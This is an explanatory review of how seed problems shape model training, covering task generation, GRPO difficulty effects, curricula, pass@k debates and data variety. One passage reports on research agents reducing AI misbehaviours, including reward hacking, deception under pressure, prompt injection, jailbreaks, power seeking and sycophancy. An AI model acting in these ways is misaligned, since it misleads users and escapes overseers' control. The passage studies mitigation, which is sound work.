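Programming benchmarks can draw on public code repositories, but most office, medical and scientific software has no comparable supply of tasks. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) produced more than 12,000 tasks for 200 applications from a few examples for each, much as Self-Instruct generated new instructions from its seed set. Each task includes an instruction, a starting state (such as a radiology program with a scan already loaded) and a way to score the result.

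A Claude Opus agent wrote five seed tasks for each application, following guidelines calling for realism, difficulty and variety. The agent ran the software, found or generated realistic data and checked that each task started correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, a cheaper model, then wrote 75 more tasks from these examples without running anything. Its prompts included all the task instructions it had already written, to discourage repetition. Automatic filters removed near-duplicates and tasks whose opening screen did not match the instruction.

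Aggarwal and colleagues mostly chose the subject matter themselves. They started with US data on about 900 occupations and used language models to estimate how much economic output depends on each of about 16,600 applications. About 3,400 of these could run in an isolated environment, and the team selected 200 to balance economic importance with coverage of occupations.

To test the value of the seeds, the team also had the cheaper model write tasks without examples.

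| | With seeds | Without seeds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state matches the task | 88.9% | 55.2% | automatic check, 10 applications |
| Typical length | 50–80 steps | 30–50 steps | qualitative comparison, 3 applications |
| Length of setup script | 50–164 lines | 40–120 lines | qualitative comparison, 3 applications |

With seeds, tasks for the Firefox browser had the user research real grant databases as an investigative journalist or a fundraiser. Without seeds, they tended to demonstrate a single feature, such as exporting a website's security certificate, which means visiting a page, clicking the padlock and downloading a file. Tasks for AstroImageJ, a program for analysing astronomical images, showed a similar difference. Moodle, which teachers use to run courses, was a partial exception, and Aggarwal and colleagues suspect the model already knew a lot about it from training.

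The first row of the table is the strongest evidence. The other two rows come from a qualitative look at only three applications, and a longer task is not necessarily a better one. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having examples. The seeds came from a more expensive agent that had used the software, so they gave the cheaper model information about what works there. A written description of the same discoveries might have helped too. The team did not train separate models on the seeded and unseeded tasks, so the effect on final capability is unknown.

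Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on a stronger model's successful attempts at the seeded tasks. They gave the stronger model, Kimi-K 2.5, up to four attempts at each of the nearly 10,000 training tasks but collected only about 2,000 successful attempts in total, so at least three quarters of the tasks produced no training example. Seeds that lead to harder, more realistic tasks can yield fewer training examples, unless the model attempting them is strong enough.

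Training on a quarter or half of the applications achieved 65–87% of the gain from the full set on those same applications, but only 22–27% on applications the model had not seen. For a model of this size (2 billion parameters), adding tasks for familiar software would be a poor substitute for covering new software.

### Research agents and the problems people choose for them

In automated research, a seed can be a research problem, with or without an idea for solving it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of unwanted behaviour to reduce in smaller language models. The researchers chose widely studied behaviours that a deployed model might plausibly show. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the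 results.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. If a model starts at 0.4 on a benchmark and reaches 0.7, it has closed half the gap. For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks.

| Target | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96 |
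| Deception | stating something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | complying with harmful requests in disguise | 67 |
| Social bias | letting a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60 |
| Privacy violation | revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57 |
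| Power seeking | taking covert or harmful actions for unneeded advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | making claims that a given source does not support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | answering confidently when it does not know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26 |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best of 44 to 221 methods, measured on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. For all ten targets, however, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Using several benchmarks for each target was important, because the improvement did not generalize when the agents optimized only one.

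Chen and colleagues then tested whether a human idea is a better starting point than the agents' own. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten targets. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement one of these ideas faithfully before they could improve or abandon it. In another 30, the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs reached similar scores. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

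The agents still used human ideas. Both groups began by reading the same survey of published research and relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed one published approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They describe their comparison as a test of who sets the direction, not of whether human ideas help.

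*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that shares some of the same researchers, found that the starting direction did matter. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. Nine agents given distinct research directions improved faster and finished with better results than nine given none. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches.

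The two studies used different problems, versions of Claude and kinds of starting points. Wen and colleagues gave deliberately vague directions and let the agents work out the details. In their preliminary tests, specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse. The human-written ideas in Chen and colleagues' study were also specific. A broad direction may lead agents to try different approaches without committing them to a plan that fails in practice, but neither study directly compares vague and specific human suggestions.

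People influenced the results more clearly by choosing the targets, since agents of this kind can work only on failures that someone has found a way to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark. The same restriction applies to their test on a much larger model, in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. But the test scored only the ten chosen failures, and the full training presumably had many other aims.

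## How the difficulty of the problems affects what is learned

A problem is most useful for training when the model solves it on some attempts and fails on others. If the model always succeeds or always fails, it learns nothing from the problem under several popular reinforcement learning algorithms. The number of problems in a seed set that contribute to training therefore depends on how difficult the set is for the model.

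### Why unanimous results teach nothing

Many self-improvement loops use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of G attempts at one problem, and a check gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip maker NVIDIA, gives the formula for the credit, or advantage, that attempt i receives:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

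Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

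In loops that fine-tune on correct attempts, such as STaR, a problem that the model always solves still adds examples to the fine-tuning set, although the model probably learns little from them.

If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, its variance on a problem with pass rate p is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 and about 0.01 at 0.01. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) uses this variance to measure how much a model can learn from a question.

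The size of the group matters too. All G attempts succeed with probability pᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, a sum that *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives as the chance of a group with no variance. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 32 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
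| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The formula is symmetric, so a pass rate of 0.99 gives the same values as 0.01.

Larger groups do not reduce the number of attempts needed to find a rare success. At a pass rate of 0.001, 512 attempts have a 40% chance of including a success, whether the loop makes them all at once or eight at a time over 64 visits to the problem, as long as the model stays the same. With a fixed amount of compute, larger groups also mean fewer problems in each training step.

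Some mixed groups are more useful than others. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, in a simplified version of GRPO, learning speed is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), where p is the pass rate. By that formula, a model learns about a fifth as fast from a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 as from one at 0.5, and less than a hundredth as fast at 0.01. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on improvement that is highest at intermediate difficulty.

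### How a fixed problem set runs down

Problems need to be harder to remain useful for training as the model improves. Suppose that training raises the pass rate of one problem from 0.5 to 0.99 and that of another from 0.1 to 0.5. The chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures falls from 99% to 8% for the first problem and rises from 57% to 99% for the second. The easiest problems in a fixed seed set therefore stop being useful first.

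If a problem is so hard that the model never solves it, training on that problem can't raise the model's pass rate on it. The problem becomes useful only if practice on other problems teaches the model to solve it sometimes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run on a task far beyond the base model's ability. Every attempt in every group failed, so the reward stayed at zero for all 156 steps.

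*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering the problems again between major training stages, using the current model to measure difficulty. It reports that a plateau could usually be traced to problems that were too easy, problems that were effectively impossible within the attempts allowed, or flaws in the data or checker that rewarded a shortcut. Flaws matter more when the model solves nearly everything. If it answers 99% of questions correctly and the stored answer is wrong for 1% of them, most of the remaining "failures" could be correct answers that the checker rejects.

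### Graded statements for a theorem prover

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), mostly at OpenAI, ran an early controlled test of whether a model can progress from easier problems to harder ones. A theorem prover has no self-play to provide it with easier problems, so they supplied statements of varied difficulty, without proofs.

Their prover was a 774-million-parameter language model trained first on the proofs in Mathlib. It then trained by expert iteration, a loop that closely resembles STaR but adds each round's proofs to those from earlier rounds.

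To control difficulty, the team wrote a program that combined well-known inequalities, such as Cauchy-Schwarz, into new ones. It produced 5,600 statements, 100 for each pairing of one of seven depths of combination with one of eight levels of complexity in the expressions. The team also gave the prover proofs of 100 other easy statements. After the loop, the prover could prove six of the 800 statements at the greatest depth. When the team repeated the search without retraining the model between rounds, the model proved none of the 800. Six is very few, but the easier statements evidently helped the prover prove some of the hardest.

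Polu and colleagues also translated 327 exercises into Lean by hand, 302 from two Art of Problem Solving textbooks and 25 from the hardest level of MATH. They compared a loop that used only Mathlib's roughly 25,000 training statements with one that added the inequalities and the exercises. The table gives results on the 244 problems of the miniF2F test.

| Prover | Solved in 1 attempt (%) | Solved in 64 attempts (%) |
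|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.9 | 33.6 |
| After the loop, Mathlib statements only | 27.2 | 35.2 |
| After the loop, with inequalities and exercises added | 29.6 | 36.6 |

The added statements raised the score by 2.4 points with one attempt per problem and 1.4 points with 64, or about six and three problems. On a separate validation set of the same size, the gains were 2.3 and 3.2 points. The statements made almost no difference on held-out Mathlib theorems.

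The larger loop made about 33,000 proof attempts per round, compared with 25,000 for the Mathlib loop. Polu and colleagues therefore included a Mathlib loop with about 50,000 attempts, and concluded that what the prover learned from the added statements had carried over to miniF2F. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of difficulty, because the exercises also resembled the test problems in subject and style, which few Mathlib statements do. The team also did not report the effects of the inequalities and the exercises separately.

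The prover solved only 100 of the 327 exercises. Polu and colleagues took this as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty, between those the prover could already solve and those it could not. AlphaProof later used a far larger supply of statements and a scheduler that favours those of suitable difficulty.

### Easier versions of hard integrals

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had a model write the missing easier problems itself. They collected 110 integrals that GPT-4o could solve but Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, could not. About half came from textbooks, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. They used ten as seeds and the other 100 as the test.

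1. The model lists changes that make an integral easier or harder, such as lowering an exponent or nesting one function in another.
2. For each seed, the program draws three to five of these changes and asks for ten variants at a time. It varies the randomness and asks the model to think like different mathematicians, because simpler prompts led to repetitive variants.
3. Each variant becomes the parent of still easier ones, to a depth of three.
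4. The model trains on the variants with GRPO. A program checks each answer by comparing it with numerical integration at five random points.

The ten seeds produced about 5,000 variants, and only five of these matched a test problem exactly.

| Llama 3.2 3B | Score on 100 test integrals |
|---|---|
| No training, one attempt | 1% |
| No training, ten attempts | 2% |
| Trained on the ten seeds alone | never above 3%, then 0% within 30 steps |
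| Trained on the variants | 82% |

Simonds and Yoshiyama credit the gradual rise in difficulty. This probably explains much of the improvement, since the model can learn almost nothing through GRPO from ten problems that it almost never solves. But the variants also increased the number of training problems 500-fold. A run on 5,000 integrals as hard as the seeds would separate the effect of difficulty from that of quantity. The starting score was also low partly because the researchers selected test problems that Llama failed.

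Some variants were harder than the problems they were meant to simplify. In the paper's example, the original problem is to integrate (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), and the first "easier" variant is x²/(x⁴ + 1). The original denominator is (x² + 1)², so the original simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), which the paper lists as the second, still easier variant. The first variant is much harder than either. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that the variants' difficulty often differed from what was intended, and about 8% of the variants were effectively unsolvable. Such mistakes do little harm under GRPO, because problems that the model never solves drop out of the update and only waste compute.

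The method also helped a stronger model. Simonds and Yoshiyama trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs on 9,000 variants of problems from past qualifying exams for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. Its score on the 20 questions of the 2025 exam rose from 50% to 73%. Further practice on variants of the questions it still missed raised the score to 90%, though this stage counted a question as solved if any answer during 100 training steps was correct. When the model did the same practice without the earlier training, it solved none of the questions it had solved with both stages, so it apparently needed the broader training first.

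### Medium problems or hard ones?

*DAPO*, the source of the DAPO-Math-17k set, also introduced dynamic sampling, a widely used way to select problems during training. The loop discards any group of attempts at a problem that are all right or all wrong, because such a group would add nothing to the update. It then draws new problems until the batch is full, but generating the discarded attempts still takes compute.

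The evidence on dynamic sampling is mixed. *Scaling Up RL* tested several changes from *DAPO* at small scale, including dynamic sampling, and found improvements of up to 5% on the 2024 AIME. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tested dynamic sampling with eight attempts per problem and found that it used more compute without improving accuracy.

Other teams filter the problems before training. *VeriGraph* (2026), which presents a data analysis system, keeps problems with a measured pass rate between 0.1 and 0.8, which means one to six successes in eight attempts. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If a problem's true pass rate is 0.1, all eight attempts fail 43% of the time, and the filter discards the problem.

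Labels such as "unlearnable" are also unreliable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined problems that earlier work had labeled unlearnable and found that the set changed a lot depending on how researchers constructed it. Performance on these problems still improved, at about a third of the rate for learnable ones.

*DARE* (2026) avoids a sharp cut-off by drawing medium problems most often while keeping some easy and hard ones, partly so that the model does not forget easy skills. *Goldilocks RL* raises another difficulty, which is that a predicted pass rate of 0.5 may only mean that the predictor can't tell whether a question is very easy or very hard. Its selector therefore predicts how much the rewards will vary. (Some loops instead reward a proposer for writing problems of suitable difficulty.)

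Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, recommend training on hard examples. They compared easy, medium, hard and random selections across several models and reasoning tasks. Training on the hardest 10% of examples, those the base model failed most often, produced gains of up to 47%, while easy examples produced gains of 3–15%. Only the models trained on hard examples improved meaningfully on the 2025 AIME.

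These findings conflict less than they seem to. The arguments for a pass rate of 0.5 are about the next training step, whereas Pikus and colleagues measured the result of a whole run. A problem that starts at 0.5 may soon reach 0.9, while one that starts at 0.1 can enter the most useful range later. Pikus and colleagues give this explanation for their result and note that the hard examples kept producing groups with both correct and incorrect answers after the easy ones had stopped.

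The studies also try to save different resources. Pikus and colleagues ask which problems to pay people to annotate when the number is limited, so it makes sense to choose the ones a model can keep learning from longest. Most filtering methods aim to save computation, so they favour problems a model learns from quickly. Hard problems are the better choice when there are few problems and plenty of compute, but medium ones are probably better for a short run on a large pool.

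The advice to use the hardest tenth also depends on the model, because hard problems help only if the model can sometimes solve them. The smaller model in *SPEED-RL* never solved about a third of its problems, which would have included all of its hardest tenth. Training on that tenth would probably have resembled the run that earned zero for 156 steps.

Part of the preference for medium problems comes from using small groups of attempts at each problem. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that a fixed group size makes *DAPO* discard most groups on hard problems, which narrows training to problems of medium difficulty. It therefore spends more attempts on problems with low pass rates. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the group size at 16 and increases the credit for correct answers to hard problems. An experiment that varied difficulty, model, group size and compute together would show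 how much of the disagreement each explains.

### Can training reach problems the base model cannot solve?

If GRPO learns only from problems that the model sometimes solves, it might make the model more reliable without extending what it can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem.

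The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

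Suppose a base model has pass rates of 0.3 and 0.01 on two problems, and training changes them to 0.9 and 0. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one model's pass rates on Minerva. After training, more problems had pass rates near 1, fewer had low but nonzero pass rates, and more had pass rates of zero.

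Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest solved GSM8K problems. The base model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32. This improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher, and they left open whether training on a larger scale could change the result.

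Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at every k tested. Size alone therefore does not explain the trained models' limits.

The best-known opposing evidence comes from ProRL, NVIDIA's method for prolonged training. Its developers argue that the pattern appears in fields where the base model is already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning elsewhere. Most of the mathematical models that Yue and colleagues tested had been trained only on GSM8K and MATH. *Scaling Up RL* describes prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, over roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. Accuracy with one attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. These gains are large, but one-attempt scores don't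 show whether the base model could solve the same problems with many attempts.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave the ProRL models that test, with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics, which partly supports the ProRL argument.

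Some apparent breakthroughs disappeared when the models were given more attempts. On one hard graph-colouring task, the trained model answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle types, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested.

Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on the same problem collection in two ways. Fine-tuning on solutions maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while *DAPO*'s algorithm reduced it on four. The training method therefore affects whether coverage shrinks, even when the problems are the same.

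In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that some apparent limits come from too few attempts. Six of them also worked on *The Invisible Leash*, so the two papers don't come from separate groups. With 16 attempts per problem, ProRL's performance levelled off after 3,000 training steps and then declined, but it started improving again with 512 attempts. Dynamic sampling also discarded fewer problems, and the hardware produced answers nearly twice as fast.

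Their explanation is that raising the probability of sampled answers can lower the probability of correct answers that the group of attempts missed, and that this risk shrinks as the group grows. They prove this for a single update under simplified assumptions and confirm it in a simulation. The revived training is good evidence that 16 attempts were too few, but weaker evidence of new abilities, since a model can improve for a long time on problems that its base model already solves occasionally.

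*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that both sides are right at different times. In this account, the model concentrates on familiar solutions early in training, which narrows the range, and explores when training is prolonged, which widens it. Wu and colleagues found an exception on two benchmarks, where coverage grew midway through training but ended below its starting level.

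A later study, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), attributes some of the rise in scores to models learning to finish their answers within the length limit. It compared 20 released models with the models they started from, using eight attempts per problem and a fixed limit on answer length. The starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. When they often hit the limit before answering, most of the change in scores came from finishing in time. At the length limit used to train ProRL, finishing in time explained the second version's whole gain on physics problems. In the other cases, most of the gain came from getting finished answers right more often.

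On each of four test sets, the share of problems that only the trained model could solve exceeded the share that only the starting model could solve by at most 2.1 points. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% held up after more sampling or a close reading. The main physics set could not show much expansion in what the model could solve, because Yang had kept only problems that a similar model sometimes solved. But the difference was also small, at most 1.8 points, on an unfiltered set of 671 harder problems.

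A small number of attempts can easily exaggerate a model's new abilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems that a base model and its trained version failed on all 16 attempts, while a modified model solved each at least once. The modified model's accuracy on these problems was 9.4% at first, but 3.6% with 256 attempts. The first figure included some luck because the researchers had picked problems that the modified model had solved. They do not count these results as evidence of new ability.

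Current evidence suggests that Yue and colleagues are mostly right about mathematics, where the problems are familiar and the reward is all or nothing. Training there mainly makes a model reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, and the model usually stops solving a few problems it had solved only rarely. The exceptions are mostly unfamiliar puzzles, for which pretraining had probably prepared the model less well.

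### Starting from a pass rate of zero

More sophisticated algorithms do not necessarily help when the base model never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a difficult path-finding task, including two that estimate the value of individual steps. None earned any reward, even after the researchers ran those two about five times longer than the others. All four worked on an easier version of the task, where the base model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

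Partial credit can help a model learn to solve problems that it never solves at first. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied programming tasks that the starting model never solved in any of its sampled attempts. Training failed when it rewarded only programs that passed every test. The researchers then added a warm-up phase that rewarded the share of tests passed. For about 450 steps, the model fully solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, and then it suddenly discovered the key strategy. By the end, its pass@k was nearly 100 points higher than the starting model's. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model's observed successes, though it comes from families of tasks in which one strategy solves many problems.

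Hints have had less success so far. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved and supplied each problem's physical set-up in five ways. The hints changed the model during training, but Yang found no clear benefit on new problems over ordinary reinforcement learning. The model's pass rate on a problem rose only after it had solved that problem at least once.

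Partial credit is also possible only with some seed tasks. A program that passes five of a programming task's 20 tests can be given some reward, but a mathematics problem with a single stored answer provides no way to score partial success. Someone has to supply easier versions of such problems, demonstrations, or another way to score incomplete work.

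## How the number and variety of the problems affect what is learned

A loop with a fixed number of training steps can use many problems once each or a few problems many times. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, repeating problems harms learning much less than one might expect, at least for models that already have a lot of mathematical knowledge. A lack of variety seems to do more harm, though much of the evidence comes from experiments that aren't loops.

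### Many problems once, or a few problems often

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fixed the total number of problems a model processed and varied how often each one came round:

distinct problems × repetitions = total.

If the total were 50,000, 25 repetitions would mean 2,000 distinct problems and 100 repetitions would mean 500. Each smaller set was a random sample with the same mix of difficulties as the full collection, and the model worked through it from easy to hard on every pass. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family and were trained with GRPO. Up to 25 repetitions caused no significant loss on 500 held-out problems from the same collection, but at 100 the models clearly overfitted.

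*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) describes a similar test on industrial optimization problems, with 400 training steps in every run. Single-attempt accuracy was 62.9% with 5,000 distinct problems, 62.7% with 10,000 and 64.6% with 20,000. Four times as many problems added less than two percentage points, and ordinary variation between runs might explain some of that.

A likely reason is that repeating a problem doesn't repeat the training data, because the model writes new attempts each time and learns from those. In pretraining, by contrast, the model trains on the same text again. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), each further pass does more damage than the last, and the damage is greater for larger models and smaller datasets.

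But fresh attempts can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on fixed solutions can tolerate repetition too. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), many passes over a small set of long written solutions worked better than one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. Part of the reason may be that repetition helps models learn to finish an answer, since they still did not reliably stop after one pass over 51,200 different examples.

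### When the count does matter

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used much smaller sets of 8, 32, 64, 512 and 2,048 problems. They kept only problems that the model being trained solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so even the smallest sets had a useful difficulty. Every training step used 64 problems, so each problem in a set of eight appeared eight times per step.

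When Qwen models trained on mathematics or science, the number of problems had almost no effect on their accuracy in the same field. Llama models needed about 512 problems or more to generalize well. The number of problems also mattered for Qwen models when they trained on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

The larger sets did not make the models learn faster at first. Rahman and colleagues compared runs at the step where the training reward of the eight-problem run levelled off, and the run with the most problems was not significantly ahead in seven of eight combinations of model and field. On mathematics, the reward levelled off after 55 steps for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and after 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A model with 2,048 problems can keep learning after a model with eight has learned to answer them all and has little left to gain from them.

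By step 302, the Qwen model had trained on each of its eight problems about 2,400 times, far more than the 100 repetitions at which Tan and colleagues saw overfitting. The comparison is rough, because Rahman and colleagues report only the score when it levelled off and the best score after that, and neither would show a later decline. Still, evidently no single number of repetitions is safe for every model and problem set.

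Prior knowledge probably explains most of the difference between the models. Qwen2.5-Math had trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematics. Rahman and colleagues also got a Llama base model to generalize from scarce data by first fine-tuning it on written-out reasoning, and this worked better with extra pretraining on mathematics. Qwen results may understate how much the problems matter. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes training a Qwen 2.5 model on the same 32 problems at every step, and suggests that the surprising result may reflect the Qwen family's known tendency to improve even with random rewards.

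### More practice is not the same as more problems

Tan and colleagues also measured how accuracy grows with the amount of data. If L is the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong and D is the number of training problems, their fit is

log L = −k log D + E,

where k and E depend on the model's size. With their fitted values for k, ten times as many problems would reduce L by about a tenth for a model with 7 billion parameters and by about a fifth for one with 32 billion.

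The curves are a weaker argument for collecting more problems than they appear, because in such a run more problems also mean more training. Tan and colleagues show that if compute is proportional to model size times the amount of data, the curve for compute has exactly the same slope as the curve for data. The curves therefore can't separate the effect of new problems from that of extra practice. In the repetition test, which does separate them, results up to 25 repetitions depended on the amount of practice rather than the number of different problems.

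Other comparisons of dataset size also fail to separate the effect of more data from that of more training. The experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 chat requests, with 15 passes over each set, so the larger sets also received more training. A score for open-ended answers rose from 34.8 to 46.4 and then 61.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 71.6% before training to 76.4% with the smallest set, but only to 79.2% with the largest. The researchers acknowledge the limitation, but the results do suggest that the number of problems needed depends on what the test measures.

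A model eventually gains little from more training on a fixed set of problems. In *RLVE* (2025), the second ProRL model, which had already levelled off, trained for another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems, and its average score on six benchmarks rose by only 0.49 points. Training for about 1,100 GPU-hours on problems from new environments, which adapt as the model trains, raised the score by 3.37 points. New problems clearly helped more than further practice at that stage, but they were also of new kinds and suitable difficulty, so the number of problems alone can't explain the larger gain.

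More compute also allows more attempts at each problem. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts rises with the compute budget and then levels off, at a point that depends partly on the size and difficulty of the dataset. On fixed hardware, the number of distinct problems in each batch mattered less than the number of attempts at each one.

### Variety in an artificial task

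Using a task that the model knows nothing about makes it easier to tell whether variety itself produces generalization. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) uses string rewriting. The model receives a rule and a string of letters, and must apply the rule at the first place it fits. For example, the rule "ana → ot" turns "banana" into "botna". Each rule counts as one instruction, and the test uses rules that the model has never seen.

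In one experiment, researchers trained small networks from scratch on a million examples each and varied only the number of different rules those examples covered. Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even though they saw thousands of examples of each training rule. Networks trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The ability emerged abruptly at around 400 rules.

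Having many rules was not enough if they were too alike. In another test, all the training rules followed restricted patterns, such as repeated letters (aaabbb), repeated groups (abcabc) or mirror images (abccba). Networks that trained on one of these patterns, or on a mixture of the first two, failed completely on less restricted rules. Networks that trained on all three also failed completely with 500 training rules, but reached high accuracy with 5,000.

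The threshold also changed with how varied the strings were. The next table shows accuracy on unseen rules when the text to be replaced appears a fixed or varied number of times in each training string, and between 1 and 20 times in the test strings.

| Occurrences in training | 2,000 rules | 1,000 rules | 500 rules | 200 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 88% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
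| 20 | 73% | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 94% | 94% | 62% | 0% |

Training on 500 rules was nearly useless when the strings were uniform but worked fairly well when they were varied. Having more rules also helped when a few of them supplied most of the examples. Under that imbalance, networks trained on 1,000 rules lost much of their accuracy, while those trained on 10,000 or more were hardly affected.

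These experiments show that variety can determine whether a network learns a general procedure or only the cases it was trained on. The networks began with no knowledge, so the ability could not have come from pretraining. For the same reason, the figure of 400 does not indicate how many seed tasks a language model needs. Most pretrained models can already rewrite strings, so Zhang and colleagues devised a harder version for Llama 2, in which the replacement word is also encrypted. More instructions helped there too. With few instructions, the model learned only to return the sentence unchanged, which is correct when the rule doesn't apply. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the work, lists the artificial setting and the lack of a theory as limitations.

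### Training in one field, testing in another

For pretrained models, the effect of leaving a field out of the training problems depends on the field. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* covers six fields, with 3,000 problems from each. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on one field at a time and tested them on all six.

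| Field | Example of a task | Gains from training on other fields? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | competition problems | yes |
| Code | writing a program that passes tests | yes |
| Science | questions collected from the web | yes |
| Logic | grid puzzles with clues | little |
| Simulation | predicting a program's output without running it | little |
| Tables | answering questions about data in tables | little |

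The team suggests that pretraining had covered the first three fields heavily, so almost any training could bring out what the model knew. The other three needed training problems from their own fields. Difficulty also mattered, since training on other fields raised scores on the easier mathematics and coding tests much more than on the AIME.

The eight-problem runs by Rahman and colleagues support this explanation. These are the gains in points on MATH-500, at the step where the training reward levelled off:

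| Model | Trained on 8 mathematics problems | Trained on 8 science problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.8 | 7.3 |

Science problems improved the general Qwen model's performance in mathematics as much as mathematics problems did. Eight science questions are unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics.

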